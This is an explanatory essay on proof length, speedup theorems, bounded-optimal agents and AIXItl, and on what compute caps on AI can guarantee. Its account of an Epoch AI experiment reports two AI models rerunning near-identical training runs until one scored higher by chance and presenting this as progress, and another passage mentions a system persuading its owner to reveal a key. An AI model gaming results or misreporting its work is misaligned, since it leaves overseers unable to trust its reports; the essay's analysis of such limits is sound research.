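- If n is good, so is n + 1. We know f(n + 1, 1) = 2 is in N. If f(n + 1, x) is in N, then f(n, f(n + 1, x)) is too, because n is good, and by premise 3 this is f(n + 1, x + 1).
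- The good things therefore form an inductive set, which includes all of N. So 5 is good, and f(5, 5) is in N.
- By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D, including f(5, 5).

Ketland says the full proof takes less than a page without abbreviations. Boolos concluded that no standard first-order system is a satisfactory model of how people recognise valid arguments.

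Ordinary arguments can also have long first-order proofs. For example, if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. A proof that uses numbers and sets takes a few lines. Ketland estimated that a first-order proof that mentions neither would probably need more than 10^8 symbols. Even the sentence "there are at least a million books in the library" would be about 10 kilometres long if written this way.

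These examples compare particular ways of writing proofs. Pudlák thought it a very distant goal to show that a result mathematicians care about, such as the four-colour theorem, has no short proof in set theory. Lower bounds on proof length in strong systems had been proved only for artificial statements.

### How much help the provers needed

Benzmüller and Kerber wrote in 2001 that automating Boolos's proof seemed "very far out of reach". *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) reported that automated provers for higher-order logic could find a short proof if people supplied suitable shorthand, and that the provers discovered the lemmas themselves.

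The computer file *Theory Boolos_Curious_Inference_Automated* contains two such definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the property that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. Given these, provers including Vampire, E and Z3 proved the conclusion automatically. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report that the definition of "inductive" alone is enough, and that the provers then finish in milliseconds. By comparison, Ketland wrote fourteen lemmas by hand and used the prover only to verify each one.

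The definitions added no axioms, because higher-order logic already includes comprehension. They specified which sets the provers should consider. Benzmüller and colleagues explain that such provers generally build proofs without cuts, which are steps that introduce a lemma and then use it. The provers therefore rarely introduce a set that the problem does not mention. Avoiding cuts makes the search more manageable, but it can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials.

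Provers that search within a fixed set of rules have this weakness, but language models can propose definitions as well as proof steps. GPT-6.2 Astra found a new technique for Majumdar's lower bound.

### The price of an axiom

Anyone can reduce the proof of a sentence to one line by making the sentence an axiom. Finding an axiom that is both useful and true is harder. If the new system is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so its short proofs don't show that anything is true. Hutter's algorithm M, for example, runs whichever program its formal system proves to be correct and fast. If that system were inconsistent, M could find a "proof" that always answering 0 is correct for any task, and would then run a program that does so.

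If S is consistent and contains arithmetic, no program can decide for every sentence α whether S + α is consistent. S + α is inconsistent exactly when S proves not-α, and no program can decide which sentences S proves. A new axiom can also be false without causing a contradiction. For example, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that S remains consistent if we add the false axiom "S is inconsistent".

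We also cannot always tell whether an axiom was needed. Carl proved that if S + not-α is undecidable, no program can determine, for every proof in S + α, whether S alone proves the same theorem. Otherwise, we could go through all proofs in S + α of up to l symbols, keep the theorems that S also proves, and search for their proofs in S. The longest of these proofs would give a computable limit on how much α can shorten proofs, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So no general method can determine whether a theorem of standard set theory needs the axiom of choice, which lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets at once.

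A short proof can also be hard to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a sentence has a first-order proof of n symbols. He wrote that if about n or n² steps were enough, a machine could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions "except for the setting up of axioms". Buss points out that if such a machine existed, P would equal NP.

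### What a limit on proof length limits

If the axioms, rules and alphabet are fixed, an agent limited to proofs of at most B symbols can prove only finitely many theorems, however clever it is. With 100 different symbols, for example, there are only about 100^B possible proofs. A limit on the number of steps is weaker, because infinitely many theorems can have proofs of k steps.

The limit still holds if the agent can introduce definitions, provided they count towards the length of the proof and use the same alphabet. Otherwise, the agent could put most of its reasoning into uncounted abbreviations, much as a Turing machine can pack many symbols into one square.

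If the agent can also choose its axioms, the length limit restricts which sentences it can prove only by requiring that each sentence fit within B symbols. How far to trust its conclusions then depends on the axioms it accepts. Even if it accepts only true axioms, any true sentence that fits within the limit has a one-line proof in some system with true axioms, because the sentence can itself be an axiom.

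A limit on steps also limits proof length, since an agent that writes one symbol per step can write at most B symbols in B steps. Which conclusions it can prove within that length depends on the logic it uses. Boolos's inference can be proved with a few thousand symbols in second-order logic, but a first-order proof would take more steps than anyone could ever provide.

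## What do these theorems say about one fixed number of steps?

In practice, a limit on computing steps is a single number, such as 10^15, but most theorems about running time compare programs as their inputs grow without bound. When Hartmanis and Hopcroft presented the speedup theorem in 1971, they noted that people usually run a program on one input or a finite range of inputs. A shorter running time on all but finitely many inputs is therefore not quite what people want.

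Two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about a fixed budget of B steps. The speedup argument is that B limits nothing, because some problems have an endless chain of faster programs, and an agent that moves along the chain will eventually reach one that finishes within B steps. The counting argument is that B always limits what an agent can do, because a machine can behave in only finitely many ways in B steps.

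### Why endless speedup does not defeat a budget

Blum's theorem proves that some functions have an endless chain of programs, each much faster than the one before. An agent can't always find the next program in the chain, because no procedure turns every program for such a function into a much faster correct one. But the speedup argument would fail even if someone gave the agent each program in turn.

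Running times are whole numbers, so if a program takes T steps on some input, at most T − 1 successive programs can each run faster on that input than the one before. Any programs after those can be faster only on other inputs.

The function f that Hartmanis and Hopcroft constructed shows how little each new program may add. For r(m) = 2^m, the program that leaves out the first k programs on the list has a table for the early inputs. On any later input n, it first marks off h(n − k) squares of tape. Since h(5) is already about 2.7 × 10^154, and no machine can mark off that many squares in 10^15 steps, the program cannot finish in that time on any input from k + 5 upwards that is outside its table. Leaving out one more program moves this limit to k + 6. The new program uses exponentially less memory on every large input, but apart from any additions to its table, it can finish on at most one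 more input within 10^15 steps.

For any program, Blum's theorem gives another that gets at least as far within every sufficiently large step limit. The speedup argument requires a program that gets further within the limit we already have, and the theorem does not provide one.

### A better exponent can make things worse

The same thing can happen with ordinary methods. Suppose an old method takes n³ steps on inputs of size n, and a new one takes 10^9 × n^2.5. These are the largest inputs each can handle:

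| Budget in steps | Old method, n³ | New method, 10^9 × n^2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 100,000 | 251 |
| 10^24 | 10^8 | 10^6 |
| 10^54 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| 10^60 | 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^20 |

The new method takes fewer steps only when n exceeds 10^18, and both methods then need more than 10^54 steps. It therefore doesn't help someone limited to 10^15 steps.

A program that takes n³/1,000 steps has the same exponent as the old method, so theorists would usually treat the two as equally fast. But with 10^15 steps it can handle inputs of size 1,000,000, ten times as large as the old method can. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* warns that the usual notation for running times hides such differences, since even 10^42 counts as just another constant.

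### Counting what B steps allow

The counting argument is valid. A program that reads at most one bit per step can read at most B bits in B steps, and there are fewer than 2^(B+1) inputs of at most B bits. If the program answers yes or no to each input, the number of possible patterns of answers is finite, at most 2^(2^(B+1)).

However, this conclusion is very weak. With B = 10, there are 2,047 possible inputs, including the empty one, and about 1.6 × 10^616 patterns of answers. Stockmeyer and Meyer point out in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity* that a machine can solve any finite yes-or-no problem in the time it takes to read the input. The designer builds a table of answers into the machine's internal states. Each state records the bits read so far, and the state at the end of the input determines the answer. Such a machine exists for every pattern, so a limit of ten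 steps rules out no yes-or-no task with inputs of up to ten bits.

Tables also make the chain of faster programs unnecessary at any one input size. Every computable yes-or-no function, with or without speedup, has a correct program that uses a table to answer all inputs of up to a million bits as fast as it can read them.

This speed requires a larger machine. A table for inputs of up to 10 bits holds 2,047 answers, while one for inputs of up to 100 bits holds about 2.5 × 10^30. Stockmeyer and Meyer conclude that any measure of a finite problem's difficulty has to account for the size of the device as well as its running time.

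### The best score within two limits

We can count both by limiting the program's length as well as its steps. For a fixed machine and a finite test (a list of inputs and a rule for scoring the answers), let C(B, L) be the best score of any program that has at most L bits and takes at most B steps per input.

C(B, L) always exists, because there are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs to compare and a finite list of scores has a highest one. Blum's theorem does not contradict this, since an endless chain of different programs must include some longer than L bits.

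In principle, we can also compute C(B, L) by brute force. We run every program for up to B steps on every input and keep the highest score. This takes about 2^(L+1) × B steps per input, so each additional bit of program length doubles the work. With L = 100 and B = 1,000,000, that is about 2.5 × 10^36 steps per input, more than five times as many as a computer performing 10^18 steps per second could have completed since the Big Bang.

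A lower bound on C(B, L) is much easier to find than an upper bound. C(B, L) is at least the score of any program we test within the limits. An upper bound has to cover every program within the limits, including those nobody has tried.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this difficulty isn't limited to brute force. The problem is to decide, given a list of yes-or-no questions with their answers, whether some program within given limits on length and time gets every answer right, that is, whether C(B, L) is a perfect score. In 1991, Ko asked how hard this problem is and showed that most of the usual proof techniques could not prove it NP-hard. Hirahara's proof avoids this obstacle. It shows that if a program could always solve the problem in polynomial time, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time program that makes random choices.

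Even a rough estimate is hard in the worst case. Hirahara considered tests that draw their questions at random from a known distribution. For some of these tests, a short and fast program gets every answer right. For others, even a slightly longer program with unlimited time does not do noticeably better than guessing. Telling these two kinds of test apart is NP-hard too. In both cases, it is easy to find some rule that fits the answers by solving a system of linear equations, but it is hard to decide whether a short program can express such a rule.

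These results do not rule out that typical tests are easy. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima studied data that need not fit any rule exactly. They proved that approximating the length of the shortest program that describes such data, to within a certain factor, is hard on average if and only if NP contains problems that are hard on average.

If L is large enough, C(B, L) is easy to find but no longer informative. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions of 1,000 bits each. A program can store all the questions and answers in about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. If B allows enough steps to look up a question, C(B, L) is a perfect score once L is slightly above a million, however difficult the questions are. Without a limit on L, the step budget affects the best possible score only when it is too small for such a lookup.

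### A proven ceiling at one size

Some finite tasks are far too large for a table, and for one of them Stockmeyer and Meyer proved a limit on what any program can do with realistic resources. The task is to decide whether sentences of up to 610 symbols are true. These sentences describe whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, and can use phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a set". With unlimited time and memory, a program can decide all of them.

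Stockmeyer and Meyer measured difficulty by the number of gates in a circuit, where each gate combines two bits into one. This measure covers both calculation and stored answers, because both require gates. They proved that every circuit for this task has more than 10^125 gates. They estimated that the known universe could hold at most 10^125 protons, even packed tightly. For sentences of up to 614 symbols, the bound also holds for circuits that make random choices and are right with probability at least 2/3.

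The proof works because a short sentence can describe a function that is very hard to compute. There are so many yes-or-no functions of a few hundred bits that most of them need a circuit with more than 10^125 gates. A sentence of at most 610 symbols can identify one of these hard functions, for example as the first in a fixed order, and state that its value on a given input is 1. A circuit that decided all such sentences would therefore compute the hard function, so it must have more than 10^125 gates.

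This also limits programs, because we can turn any program of L bits that always stops within B steps into a circuit whose number of gates is at most a modest fixed power of B + L. No program with a realistic length and step budget can therefore decide all the sentences. The bounds for sorting and matrix multiplication also hold at particular sizes, but only for programs that work only by comparing numbers or doing arithmetic on them, while this bound covers every kind of program. It applies only to deciding all the sentences, though, since a program could pass a test of a million of them by storing the answers.

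### The best agent for a given machine

An agent often has to act before it has finished working out the best action. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed a definition of the best agent under this condition. They rejected the older ideal of always choosing the best action because no real program can meet it. For example, a chess program that would eventually find the right move might take 10^50 times too long.

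Their definition starts with a machine, a set of environments and a measure of how well things turn out. A program's value is its average result across the environments when it runs on that machine in real time. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the machine has a higher value.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess against human grandmasters. Its 2^26 bits of memory can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the best expected results, for the same reason that C(B, L) exists. It is just as hard to identify as C(B, L), and Russell and Subramanian do not say which program it is.

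For much simpler agents, they could find the best program. In one example, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action, here called X, Y and Z. When the deadline arrives, it takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. Slower procedures give better results:

| Program | Value if the deadline is at 10 seconds | Value if the deadline is random, from 0 to 10 seconds |
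|---|---|---|
| X (2 seconds, quality 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Y (5 seconds, quality 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Z (7 seconds, quality 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| X, then Y | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Z is best if the agent is sure to have ten seconds. With a random deadline, Z finishes in time in three cases out of ten, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running X and then Y gives quality 0.2 for deadlines between two and seven seconds, and 0.5 for later ones, so its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

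Russell and Subramanian also proved that agents of this kind can learn nearly optimal programs from experience if a learning method can come close to the best procedure for each running time. This is possible because the agents only have to choose and order a few procedures, rather than search through all possible programs.

Russell has since published an updated argument for formally defining intelligence as bounded optimality. Lieder (2020) applied the idea to people, defining rational thinking as the best use of the mind's limited time and computing resources.

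### Where speedup leaves no best agent

Bounded optimality depends on the exact machine, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser, asymptotic version. An agent is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some constant k, making its machine k times as fast lets it do at least as well as any rival on the original machine. This has to hold in the worst case, in all environments above some level of complexity. They speed up the agent's machine instead of giving the agent more time because agents may decide how long to think.

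This looser standard allows one program to handle many kinds of deadline. The program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. None of the three procedures above finishes within one second, so the program runs X twice and then Z. On a machine four times as fast, it first finishes X after half a second and finishes Z after 2.75 seconds. Its value with the random deadline is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

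Speedup becomes a problem when the agent has to compute a function and only correctness and speed matter. Russell and Subramanian proved that, in that case, an agent is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its running time is within a constant factor of every competing agent's.

Suppose the function has r-speedup with r(m) = 2^m, and an agent computes it in T(n) steps. Another agent then needs at most log₂ T(n) steps on all large inputs. A machine k times as fast reduces the first agent's time to the equivalent of T(n)/k steps on the original machine, which is still more than log₂ T(n) once T(n) is large enough. Even with k = 1,000,000, this happens once T(n) exceeds about 25 million. No constant k is large enough for all inputs, so the function has no asymptotically bounded-optimal agent.

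On any particular machine with a finite set of programs, the same function still has a bounded-optimal agent. But no single program for that function stays within a constant factor of all the others as the inputs grow.

The asymptotic definition also needs a small correction. Taken literally, it requires a single level of complexity beyond which the agent matches every rival. Whatever that level is, we could choose a rival that stores all the answers for one higher level. If its machine can look them up quickly, this rival would beat almost any agent at that higher level, so hardly any problem would have a best agent. Letting the level depend on the rival fixes this, as the finitely many exceptions do in Blum's theorem. A function with large speedups has no best agent under either version.

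### Hutter's time-limited agent

Hutter approached the problem from the other direction by defining an agent that outperforms all others within certain limits. He began with an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This theory is also called Universal AI, and Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) treat it as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

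No program can compute AIXI's choices, so Hutter designed a computable substitute, AIXItl, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It competes with every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle consists of one action and the observation that follows. In each cycle, a competing program has to propose an action and estimate the reward it will lead to. AIXItl works like this:

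1. Before the first cycle, go through all possible proofs of a fixed length. Keep every program of at most l bits for which there is a proof that it never overestimates its reward.
2. In each cycle, run all these programs for up to t steps each. If a program doesn't finish, count its estimate as 0.
3. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate. Give the resulting observation to all the programs and start the next cycle.

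The proofs are necessary because a program could otherwise be selected just for outputting an enormous reward estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any competing program with a short enough proof.

AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps per cycle, up to a constant factor, rather than the t steps its name suggests. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, that is about 1.3 × 10^36 steps for each action. Checking proofs of p bits takes about p² × 2^p steps before the first cycle, or about 10^307 for proofs of 1,000 bits. Hutter gave the same formulas in an earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. AIXItl therefore shows that an agent using far more than t steps per cycle can match every qualifying agent limited to t steps, but it does not show what the best agent within that limit can do.

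Hutter thought that perhaps no agent limited to t steps per cycle could match all others with the same limit. This is consistent with the existence of bounded-optimal agents, because his standard of comparison is stricter. Russell and Subramanian reduce each agent's results to a single average, and some agent must have the highest. Hutter requires the best agent to do at least as well as every other agent in every situation, but one program may do better in some situations and another in others.

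AIXItl can also miss good agents. A program may act well but need too long to justify a high estimate of its own performance, or its estimates may never be too high but have no short proof of this. Since AIXItl can switch programs at any time, each one must be able to continue what another has begun, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's game of chess. He expected a direct implementation to be possible only for toy problems at best, and thought that removing the factor of 2^l without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult.

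## What does a compute cap guarantee about an AI system?

Proposals to cap AI computation usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips use. The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives exact figures in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an online essay from 2025. He wants governments to impose two hard limits, which they could adjust later:

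- The computation that goes into any output of an AI model, including the model's training, may not exceed 10^27 FLOP.
- A model in operation may not exceed 10^20 FLOP per second.

The second limit is roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. A system running at this speed would perform 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

Aguirre thinks these caps could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He promises time and some control, but no lasting guarantee. He calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but values it because inspectors can measure it. He concedes that better algorithms may require a lower limit or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. The computation needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he says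 a cap would not stay useful for very long if the most capable AI systems improved as quickly.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has unusually strong capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers may still train such models, but they take on extra safety duties. The European Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

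According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, developers could train dangerous models in monitored data centres without crossing a threshold if nobody lowers it in time. Later they could train them on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible. On this view too, a cap only delays dangerous models, and the length of the delay depends on how fast training methods improve.

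### Fewer operations, cheaper operations and larger runs

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47 per cent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold per year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

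A price can fall even if the number of operations doesn't, because chips get cheaper and sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for the best-value models of 2024 and 2025. They then looked only at models whose weights anyone can download. Any company can offer to run such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices and got a factor of about 3 per year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

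Only this last factor weakens a cap that counts FLOP. Cheaper chips and smaller profits let more people afford 10^27 FLOP, but they do not change what 10^27 FLOP can achieve.

Estimates for training vary more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 per year, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8 to 6.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models that reached the same capability at different times. It found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the data were sparse and the paper calls this method quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 across several studies.

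These differences matter a great deal for a cap. Suppose a dangerous model needs exactly 10^27 FLOP today, and the requirement falls at a constant rate:

| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after three years | Time until eight H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^26 | 12 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 7.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 3.6 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2 years |

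The last column assumes that the chips run at full speed all year, which gives about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Extrapolating from the rate of algorithmic progress in large training runs probably makes small clusters look too powerful, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined the usual estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give hardware over the same period. Most of the measured gain at 2023 scale came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers. The rate measured on the largest runs may therefore not continue as the compute required for a run shrinks.

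Developers have also made their runs larger, and a cap can stop that directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year and has probably passed 10^26 FLOP. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would grow to Aguirre's limit in about 17 months. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the combined gain equals a 15-fold yearly increase in computation with unchanged methods. Once developers reached the cap, only the threefold yearly gain from better methods would remain.

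It isn't always clear which kind of progress a measurement shows. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The forum contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a possible explanation that doesn't require discoveries to have suddenly sped up. According to gw's account, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and make up for the missed increases in size within a few months. If this is what happened, a cap on the size of runs would have prevented part of the acceleration.

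The loss could also serve as the limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on levels of loss and other measurements, and not pass each level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out drawbacks. Unlike a cap in FLOP, a limit on loss does not weaken when someone finds a more efficient method, because that method reaches the limit with less computation. But the loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within the limit and still use this stage to make its model much more capable.

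### Would a cap stop the search for better methods?

A cap could last longer if it also slowed the research that undermines it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used to develop two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

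About half of the innovations would have been possible under a very strict cap on either total computation (the amount that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model) or hardware (eight H100s). The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about one 25-millionth of Aguirre's cap of 10^27.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways to compute a mathematically identical result. Researchers can test such a method without training a whole model, but they may need many chips to do it. ZeRO, a way to spread training over many processors, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so the eight-chip cap would have blocked the original experiments.

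Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His study could understate or overstate the effect of a cap. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies kept secret, so the real research used more computation than he counted. But researchers working under a cap would use computation more carefully, and might look for innovations that need less of it.

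Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total required also rose 2.5-fold per year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A cap at that level might slow this research, but Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that computation restricts research more than such counts suggest, because the most valuable innovations work only at large scale. He and his colleagues tested several innovations on a small language model. Combining three that help at any scale made training about 3.5 times as efficient, but the transformer can give gains of 10-fold to 50-fold in large models. Josephson estimates that innovations that work only at large scale account for perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain so far.

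Barnett's figure for the transformer complicates this argument. The transformer's inventors found the most important innovation of all with modest experiments, although later developers needed large runs to get its full benefit. Josephson also reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that experiments on hundreds of H100s are small only by the standards of the largest companies. Even so, he expects hardware limits to slow progress rather than stop it, and warns that large gains might occur below a regulator's threshold.

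*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses more recent evidence about Anthropic, from an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which METR guessed was mostly due to AI, while its training computation had grown no faster than before. This counts against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra computation. Davidson still finds it plausible that computation will limit the speed-up later, perhaps at several times the present pace. Anthropic also had far more computation than Barnett's strict caps would allow, so its experience does not show how research would go under them.

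### Is there a ceiling on better methods?

Blum's theorem gives no reason to expect the gains to continue forever. It concerns functions that a program must compute correctly on infinitely many inputs, while AI researchers measure progress by scores on finite tests. For any such test, and any limits B on steps and L on program length, some program achieves the best possible score, C(B, L). But nobody can compute that score for a large AI system, so any stated maximum is an estimate.

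Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) suggests that better software could make computation about 10^12 times as effective. The estimate compares AI training with human learning:

1. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP during a lifetime of learning.
2. A future model, which Forethought called GPT-6 and expected to need 10^29 FLOP, would use 10^5 times as much. If each operation were equally useful in both, software could improve by at least that factor.
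3. Better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's could add another factor of 10^4 to 10^10.
4. The total is therefore 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12.

Forethought presents this as a rough note and has limited confidence in the method. The second step assumes that an operation in a brain does as much work as one on a chip, and the third relies on judgement about how much room for improvement evolution left. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the brain before birth.

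Even if the estimate is right, it should do little to reassure someone who sets a cap. With software 10^12 times as effective, 10^27 FLOP would achieve what 10^39 would with the methods that Forethought started from. Software would reach that point in 25 years if it became three times as effective each year, and in 12 years if it became ten times as effective. Forethought's figure for human learning is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, so if software ever learned as efficiently as a person does, the cap would allow enough compute to train a model with human abilities many times over.

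A ceiling on methods restricts developers only if they get close to it. Until then, their progress depends on how quickly they can find better methods, and an experiment by the research group Epoch AI suggests that AI models were not yet good at this. In the experiment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 16 days on eight chips, to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each had to invent a way to improve a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

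On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training times, it achieved only 15 per cent, and Sol seemed to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports made this look like progress. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still failed to match its method, so both finding an idea and carrying it out were difficult.

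This is evidence about two models and one invention. It shows that a method can exist without an agent being able to find it, but not that the better method was out of reach with the computation allowed, since human researchers had already found it. People who set a cap may be able to rely on agents missing such methods for a while. Owen and Bye expect this to change, because the newest models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

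### What 10^20 operations cannot do

Some guarantees do not depend on forecasts. A system running for one second at Aguirre's rate limit can perform 10^20 operations. What we can rule out depends on how much we assume about the program and the task.

The safest limits are based on how much a program must read or write. Suppose a system has to certify that none of 10^21 new records contains an error, and each operation can read at most one record. After 10^20 operations, any program has left at least nine tenths of the records unread. If the only error is in one of those, the program behaves exactly as it would if there were no error, and wrongly certifies the records. Choosing the records at random doesn't help much, because the program then finds a single error at most one time in ten.

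The first condition is that the rule counts reading as an operation and fixes how much data one operation can handle, because the number of steps a task takes depends on the machine. A cap in FLOP does not fully meet this condition. It counts additions and multiplications but not fetching a record from memory or comparing two words, and it may count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. The second condition is that the records are new to the system. If it had access to them earlier, it could have checked them then and stored the result.

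For some tasks, a proved lower bound rules out much more. One example is multiplying two square matrices with 1.1 billion rows each. Writing down the product takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, which would not by itself prevent a system from finishing within a second. But OpenAI proved in November 2026 that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, or about 1.1 × 10^20 for matrices of this size. The bound applies to any method, including future ones, that uses only arithmetic on the entries and gives the exact product for all matrices. It does not apply to a program that computes an approximate product, which is often good enough in AI.

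The school method can handle only about 3.7 million rows in the same second. Where the limit falls between 3.7 million and 1.1 billion rows depends on which methods people have found. A cap based on the school method would have been wrong as soon as Strassen published a faster one in 1969.

Limits on codebreaking, for example, rest on an unproved hypothesis. Suppose the system has to recover the key to an encrypted message, and the key consists of 128 random bits. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. Even at one key per operation and 10^20 operations per second, testing them all would take about 100 billion years. A second is therefore far too short, provided no attack is much faster than trying the keys. Nobody has proved that this is true of any cipher in practical use, and the 3SUM hypothesis also looked safe until a faster program refuted it in October 2026. The system could also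 get the key without computing it, for example by persuading its owner to reveal it.

If we know exactly which program will run, we can often work out a limit on what it can do without any theorem about other programs. For example, a language model might have a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and use all of them for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. It then needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At Aguirre's limit, the model can write at most 50 million tokens in one second. Writing out the whole numbers from 1 to 100 million takes at least one token per number, so the model cannot do it in that time.

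This guarantee is easy to lose. If the model may write and run programs, it can write a few lines of code that print all 100 million numbers with roughly a billion simple operations. A developer could also replace the model with a smaller one that gives similar answers, or one that uses only some of its parameters for each token. To keep the guarantee, an inspector would have to ensure that nobody changes the model and that the model cannot start other programs. Aguirre describes chips that could provide cryptographic proof of which code, data and amount of computation went into training a model. Such a proof could identify the model, but would not by itself limit the programs the model writes.

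There is no known lower bound on the number of operations needed for the tasks a cap is meant to prevent, such as deceiving a person or planning a cyberattack. These tasks have many possible solutions and no exact definition, so the counting arguments used for sorting and the algebraic arguments used for matrices do not apply. A cap can still make these tasks harder in practice, but how much harder is an empirical question.

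### Computation that does not count

A limit on computation during operation doesn't cover computation during training. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP in training to answer one difficult question and stores the answer in the model. The trained model can then give the answer at once, although the same calculation would take more than 11 days in operation at Aguirre's rate limit. In C(B, L), a limit on operation restricts the number of steps B, but the program's L bits can hold the results of any amount of computation done in training.

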